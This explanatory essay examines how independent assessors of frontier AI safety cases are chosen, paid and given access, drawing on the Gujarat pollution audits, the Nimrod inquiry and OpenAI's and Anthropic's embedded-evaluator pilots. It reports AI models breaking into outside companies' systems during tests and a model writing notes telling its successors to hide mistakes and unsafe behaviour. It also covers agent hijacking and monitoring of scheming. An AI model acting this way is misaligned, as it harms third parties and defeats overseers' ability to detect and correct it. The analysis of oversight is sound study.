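METR and the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case each worked outside the company whose argument they judged. Many people would call them independent, a word that covers several arrangements, each of which protects against a different problem.

### What independence can mean

In its weakest form, independence means that someone other than the author assesses the work, perhaps a colleague or another department. This assessor may notice mistakes that the author has stopped seeing, but still works for the developer, which wants to release the product. An outside organization may still depend on the developer for much of its income. It escapes that pressure only if the developer neither chooses nor pays it.

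An assessor from a separate organization can be under as much pressure as one from a separate department of the same company, or more. An internal auditor who reports to the board and has a secure job may find it easier to object than an outside consultant whose contract is up for renewal next month.

Engineering standards require more separation between assessors and the people whose work they assess as the stakes rise. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Each has four levels of stringency, which determine who may assess the safety work. The levels in the two standards correspond only in rank order.

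| Level | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | A different person | No assessment required |
| Second | A different person or department | Assessment recommended, by a different person |
| Third | A different department or organization | Someone with a different direct manager |
| Highest | A different organization | A different department or organization |

Where IEC 61508 offers two options, the stricter one applies if the design is new or complex, or if the developer has little experience with similar designs. Frontier AI would usually count as both new and complex.

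Both standards define independence by separate management and resources. Neither prevents a manufacturer from choosing and paying its own assessor, and IEC 61508 lets a large company use a sufficiently separate part of itself as the "different organization". An AI developer could therefore follow the strictest row of the table and still be assessed by someone who depends on it for income.

### The case for a neutral assessor

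Developers tend to favor their own arguments, which is why Barrett and colleagues described writing a safety case as motivated reasoning. Developers also gain from a positive verdict, because they lose revenue and perhaps their lead over competitors if a release is delayed, while much of the harm from releasing an unsafe system would fall on other people.

This can distort the decision even if the developer is honest and has the facts right. In the earlier example, a reviewer should require 95% confidence because a wrongful approval is 19 times as bad for society as a wrongful refusal. If the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm from a wrongful approval but all of the harm from a wrongful refusal, releasing would be in its own interest at 79% confidence.

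In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that other industries already take such decisions away from the interested party. Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, and drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea. They point to incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests, and say the public knows about these only because the developers disclosed them. The claim fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, since the company that OpenAI's models attacked had noticed suspicious activity itself.

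None of this shows that neutral assessors reach more accurate verdicts. To test that, someone has to change who chooses and pays the assessors, then compare their reports with the truth.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment of this kind comes from environmental regulation. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking proper measurements cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

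Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
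- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

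| | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Here "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors seem to have invented figures that made a plant look compliant without attracting attention. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the particle readings show that it did not end them.

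The change must have come from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. A firm's professional character presumably did not vary between its clients.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where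 pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because all the reformed plants got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They expect the parts to work best together. Without random assignment of auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

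### Which parts would work for AI?

Random assignment and central payment could transfer to AI, because neither depends on what the assessor measures. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign assessors at random and pay them from the fees. The developer could then no longer dismiss an assessor for a harsh verdict or reward one for a lenient verdict. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, which is high. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months, and an assessor paid for only one person-month would be tempted to skim, much as Gujarat's auditors skipped their measurements.

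Assignments would also have to last longer. A pollution auditor can visit an unfamiliar factory and take a sample the same day, but an AI assessor may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where it takes time to understand a client. But a long relationship also gives the assessor more time to become sympathetic to the company.

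Back-checks and accuracy bonuses work only when two people can measure the same quantity separately. Parts of an AI safety case meet that condition. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, check that the logs match the reported scores, or recount the answers to a staff survey. METR found a miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey, so such checks would be worthwhile.

No instrument can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", so a second assessor could only give a second opinion. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with each other, they would learn to predict their colleagues' views.

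Even in Gujarat, the bonus mainly rewarded auditors for avoiding bias. The formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so an auditor whose high and low errors canceled out could earn as much as one who made none.

The plants' response would also be hard to reproduce unless a bad verdict had consequences. The worst polluters cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An AI developer that can release its model whatever the assessor concludes has much less reason to change anything after a more honest assessment.

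Finally, the task in Gujarat was easy for an honest auditor, who only had to take a sample and report the result. An honest assessor of a frontier model may still not know whether the model is hiding its abilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing who pays assessors can make them more truthful, but it shows little about whether they would understand difficult evidence any better.

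### An independent adviser that did not read the case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, a defense company, had written the first two parts of the aircraft's safety case, and a team at Britain's Ministry of Defence had written the third. QinetiQ, another company, was the independent adviser.

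Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and reported in 2009. He concluded that the accident was avoidable and that all three organizations had failed, as summarized in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* call the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case had been the best chance to find design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

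The inquiry found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but did not read them. It never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry accepted the work. It later signed off on that work anyway. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

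QinetiQ was a separate organization whose customer was the ministry, so it was more independent of BAE than many assessors are of the companies they assess. But the ministry team had a conflict of interest because it employed QinetiQ as its adviser, wrote part of the safety case and decided whether to accept it. If QinetiQ had raised serious problems, it would have made trouble for its own customer.

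Still, the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. A neutral adviser would also have missed the open hazards if it had not read the reports, and even after reading them it might still have shared the belief that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Random assignment and central payment would not have corrected either problem. Something like a back-check might have, because anyone who compared QinetiQ's approval with BAE's list of hazards would have seen that most of the work was unfinished.

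The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can get through review with most of its hazards unresolved, even when an independent adviser has been formally appointed. One accident can't show how often independent advisers fail, and nobody writes a comparable report when an adviser finds a fault and the aircraft lands safely.

### A market of licensed verifiers

The leading American proposal for neutral assessment of AI relies on competition between private companies. As Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes it, the government would set a safety standard in terms of outcomes, and licensed bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would compete to check whether AI systems meet it. Developers who opt in would get a trusted mark of approval and some legal clarity. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would instead require the largest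 developers to use a licensed verifier.

Freedman makes the political case in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Freedman concludes that no federal agency can be truly independent, and that the government should separate measuring how dangerous AI systems are from deciding what to do about it. Private verifiers would do most of the measuring and politicians would make the decisions. He expects competition to keep the science up to date, because the verifiers best at finding risks and affordable remedies would keep getting work. A verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

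The two jobs are harder to separate than this suggests. How much proof a reviewer should require depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act (2026), the public standard is "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Unless the government defines "adequate", each verifier has to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is the political decision Freedman wants to leave to politicians.

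Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl compares the proposed verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could take its business to another. The agencies had government certification, as the AI verifiers would, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price.

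Research on credit ratings supports part of this account. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them. They also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Both results are consistent with fees distorting judgment, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither study randomly assigned who paid.

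Shopping for a verdict can also cause harm when every verifier is honest. Suppose that five verifiers do careful work but differ in their judgments, and that each has a 20% chance of approving a certain inadequate safety case. If the developer has to accept whichever verifier the regulator assigns, the case has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can ask all five in turn and use any approval it gets, and their errors are independent, the chance is

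1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

None of the verifiers is biased, but their judgments vary randomly, so letting the developer choose between them biases the result toward approval. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached would help, and assigning verifiers at random would prevent the problem.

Scholl replies that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science, because a verifier that gets its clients by lottery has no reason to be better than its rivals. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment could not compete for clients either, but in the second year the more accurate ones earned more. A regulator could likewise reward better AI verifiers with higher fees or more assignments, if it could tell which ones were better.

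Fathom's closest answer to Scholl is that the government could revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This would work well for failures that happen often, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the systems that a lenient verifier approves have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those that a strict verifier approves have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lenient verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the strict one a 99.5% chance, so the regulator could hardly tell them apart by their clean records. It would also need to look at smaller failures, such as a test that a verifier accepted and another team could not reproduce. Neither Fathom's statement nor Freedman and Hadfield's article says who should choose and pay the verifiers, which is the center of Scholl's objection.

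Some proposals change the financial incentives instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers, and would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. This is an advantage, but an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it might give too little weight to a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers need trusted independent verification before they can price such risks. If they are right, insurance could not replace the verifiers.

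Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models and so have an interest in the growth of auditing, but these recommendations would restrict auditors as well as developers.

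### What neutrality leaves in place

Even if a regulator solved the problem of payment, its assessors would still disagree. The NeurIPS committees and the medical raters had no obvious stake in the results, yet they often disagreed. Having no personal interest in the result removes one cause of bias but does little to reduce noise.

Whether a neutral assessor judges better than the developer's own reviewer therefore depends on how much each of them knows. Measuring both kinds of error in percentage points of confidence,

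typical error = √(bias² + noise²)

Suppose the developer's reviewers overestimate safety by 15 points on average, with a spread of 10 points between them. Neutral assessors have no bias, but their spread may be larger if they don't know the system as well. The last column assumes that the three assessors' random errors are independent.

| | Bias | Noise | Typical error of one assessor | Typical error of an average of three |
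| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's reviewers | 15 | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Neutral and well informed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Neutral and poorly informed | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

In this example, a single poorly informed outsider does slightly worse than an insider, despite having no bias. Three such outsiders do better than three insiders, because averaging the insiders' judgments doesn't remove the bias they share. Neutral assessment is therefore most useful when a regulator can hire more than one assessor. These numbers are invented, and real outsiders will share some errors, especially if they have similar training or all believe that a long record of safe use is enough to show that a system is safe.

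Expertise may be the harder constraint. Freedman and Hadfield say that technical talent is not what's missing, since groups such as METR, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the relevant knowledge. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff verifiers for a strong regime, and that training more may take longer than many realize. Both could be right if a few organizations can do the work well but not at the scale the proposals require. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A long waiting period before they could join an auditor would make the auditor more neutral but, at least for a while, less expert.

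Assessors also need information that only the developer has. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

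Even an assessor who could rule out deception would be limited by what the developer knows. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins months after they happened, when it checked its records in response to OpenAI's announcement. If a neutral assessor had asked a month earlier whether its models had ever attacked an outside system, Anthropic could have answered "no" in good faith. The assessor would have needed to search the records herself and know what to look for to find the break-ins.

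## Who assesses frontier AI from outside, and on what terms?

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside assessors, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. In principle, these evaluators could search a developer's records themselves, which would have been necessary to find Anthropic's break-ins. The value of their verdicts depends on the terms of each agreement: what they can see, who picks the questions, who pays, how long they have, what they can publish, and whether a bad verdict can stop a release.

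OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

| Assessor | Developer | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
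| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
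| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | The two companies are business partners |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

### Why work inside the company?

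Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of several areas, including scheming, hacking and planning for laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone. Third, the model may recognize the test. In an example of the first problem, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from an internal testing ground, so a test of the final version would have come too late.

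Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", in which they examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes to later versions of itself with instructions to conceal mistakes and unsafe behavior from users. A model that had learned to hide its mistakes might do well in a final test, but the training records could show when it learned to. The records would help less if a model never wrote down the motives it was hiding.

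Testing a finished product still works well when the question is whether someone can break into it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A working attack leaves reviewers little to disagree about. But if CAISI had stopped before trying that combination, its report would have been falsely reassuring, and readers could not have known.

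### What the assessors can see

OpenAI's assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each agreement sets its own limits. UA.News reports that Apollo can study relevant code and training results and send questions to versions of a model saved partway through training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavorable.

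That last promise will be hard to check. Almost everything about how a company trains a frontier model is intellectual property, so OpenAI could usually give an acceptable reason for withholding a document. Secrecy can be legitimate, since a leak could help competitors or hackers. But an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't judge whether the stated reason was the true one.

Critics say the terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). METR had said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar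 questions (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo can talk only to employees on an approved list, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." Staff on the list benefit from knowing that they are allowed to speak. But an employee who isn't on it and has bad news about the company must first let the company know that she wants to talk.

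### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records for that investigation.

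The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also feared the firings would discourage their former colleagues from speaking freely.

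OpenAI denies this. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also says that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. It agreed with the letter that the industry should preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and said it was still committed to embedded assessors.

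The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the accounts may be partly compatible. A company can apply its confidentiality rules strictly to people whose work with outsiders was useful and well meant. Either way, OpenAI's employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved outside assessors, so cautious people will probably say less. An assessor who interviews ten employees and hears no complaints should be less reassured than she would have been before October, because frightened employees would also keep quiet.

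### Who chooses the questions?

Apollo Research had considerable influence over the questions it asked, at least on paper. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make confidently to continue safely. In the paper, a model "subverts" its developers if it tries to undermine the methods they use to align or control it or its successors.

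1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitoring would detect any reasoning about it.

OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess essentially the same four claims. These claims could serve as the upper part of a safety case, and OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its own safety cases.

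The third claim shows why scope and access matter so much. Suppose that Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of a model's use inside OpenAI and finds no attempted subversion. With 95% confidence, it could then say that

rate of attempts < 3 / number of records checked

or fewer than three in 10,000. If employees had used the model ten million times, there could still have been almost 3,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognize an attempt when it saw one. Software could search all ten million records, but then the third claim would depend on the fourth, that the monitoring works.

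METR had less say, because OpenAI chose the training run and METR sets its own priorities only within it. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. He is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI picked good partners, but he notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That would be easier to check than whether a model is scheming, because an auditor could compare written commitments with records of what people did.

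Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the agreed scope within three weeks. Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, and this would be an obvious case for it.

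If Apollo's description is accurate, even a favorable verdict would add little confidence. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in each of the four claims and treats them as independent. She is then 41% confident that all four are true. If Apollo's work raised her confidence in only the first claim, to 99%, that figure would rise to 51%. If it raised her confidence in each of the four to 99%, the figure would be 96%. Evidence from one part of one model's training might not be enough to establish even the first claim.

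### Money and other business

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access or reporting. The two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

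Accenture's partnership is the kind of relationship the letter warns about. A central fund for fees, like the one in Gujarat, would not solve this problem, because Accenture would still have the partnership to protect. But a company of Accenture's size depends less on any one client than a small research group would, so its incentives depend partly on how much the partnership is worth to it.

According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI paid its earlier outside testers in either money or subsidized computing power, and the payment never depended on favorable results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, though a tester may still hope to be invited back.

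Some assessors also sell products. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says that the company is now a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and that it offers Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. Apollo is also assessing whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect subversion. More customers may want Watcher if Apollo finds that developers' own monitoring is weak, but if Apollo hopes to sell Watcher to those developers, it may prefer not to offend them. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules bar individuals from evaluating any organization in which they have a financial interest. The rules are sensible, but they can't remove the company's own financial interest in the results.

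thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, because the company will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug their training runs. This may well make the models safer, but a company that helps to fix a system is poorly placed to assess it neutrally afterwards.

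### What the assessors can publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on its remaining questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

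The rule about employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a reader couldn't tell whether the undisclosed point was trivial or alarming. Engineers can be mistaken, and the rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors. But it works less well for problems that leave no written record, which interviews are most useful for finding.

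Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for the public as well as for OpenAI. But Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi, though those models are the main reason for putting assessors inside the company.

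Apollo's terms are better in one respect than those METR accepted for its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, which let Anthropic veto publication. Apollo has the right to describe its own limits, and the public knows about the dispute over scope because Apollo used that right to complain. Readers of its final reports will therefore know to check how much of the original plan was kept.

### Four levels of assurance

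Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would give readers a short way to say how far an assessor had to trust the developer.

| Level | Evidence | What auditors can assess | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides and says | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on company statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
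| AAL-3 | Enough to take fewer assumptions for granted | A fuller range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The full range, even if the company is dishonest | Not yet feasible |

The non-public evidence could include the inner workings of models, training methods, staff interviews, and records of how managers make safety decisions and how the company allocates computing power. An auditor could use the computing records to discover, for example, a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining the whole company because tests of a single model can miss risks from the company's security or management. They also want auditors to define their own criteria instead of just checking the developer's chosen methods.

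OpenAI's pilots seem closer to a deep version of AAL-1 than to AAL-2, because they cover selected models and questions and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. Still, Apollo is supposed to see training records that outsiders have rarely seen, which goes beyond an ordinary AAL-1 review. Anthropic's plan would come closer to AAL-2 if Accenture really can observe training, speak freely with staff and examine how Anthropic deploys its models.

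A higher level reduces the developer's influence over the verdict, but two auditors with all the records they wanted could still disagree about whether a model was hiding its abilities.

### Time and people

Six people working full time for four months would give Apollo 24 person-months, six times what one round of the DeepMind review took. Other assessors have had far less time. METR and Redwood sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for a total of six days.

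METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to read about eight a minute. The researchers therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers and the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, wrote that these agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong. More AI assistance will not necessarily solve the shortage of time, because someone has to check the assistants' work.

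A four-month study of a model may appear after the developer has replaced it. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

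They suggest periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Apollo's work could be useful as a review of the first kind even if it comes late. If Apollo found that OpenAI regularly ignores warning signs in training, that finding would probably apply to the next model too, while a good test score for the old model might not. Transluce and OpenAI are planning a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access, so at least one of the pilots may be repeated.

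AI companies turn to the same few organizations for outside assessment. METR is assessing a training run at OpenAI, investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. This lets it compare companies, but any blind spot it has could affect its verdicts on all of them. If METR has to choose between assessing one company a second time and assessing another for the first time, it may reasonably choose the new company, and nobody would then learn how much its verdicts vary.

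### Can a verdict stop a release?

Under the current pilots, OpenAI still decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. In the planned second assessment, OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results influence its release decisions. Transluce would have no veto, but it could learn whether a bad result had ever changed a decision.

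In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to use independent external auditors. OpenAI says its pilots support this commitment, which it describes as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could satisfy that description by confirming that the controls exist and work as intended, without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, and worries that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment.

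American state law has mostly focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that outsiders played little part. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with the assessors. SB 813 proposed that state-designated private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Certification would come closer to a judgment of safety than registration would, since a registered auditor might check only whether a company followed a rule.

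States can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but unlike a safety case, which is supposed to come first, it begins after something has gone wrong.

The European Union has more power to intervene. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The European Commission can run its own evaluations with the help of independent experts, and can ultimately restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following an accompanying voluntary code of practice. Under the code,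 the developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether its model meets them, and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. This is much closer to a safety case than to a checklist, because the developer must justify a conclusion about risk.

Outside evaluators have a smaller role in the code. They test the model, but the developer judges whether the results are good enough. The developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organizations can do this work, so developers may be able to use the second exception often.
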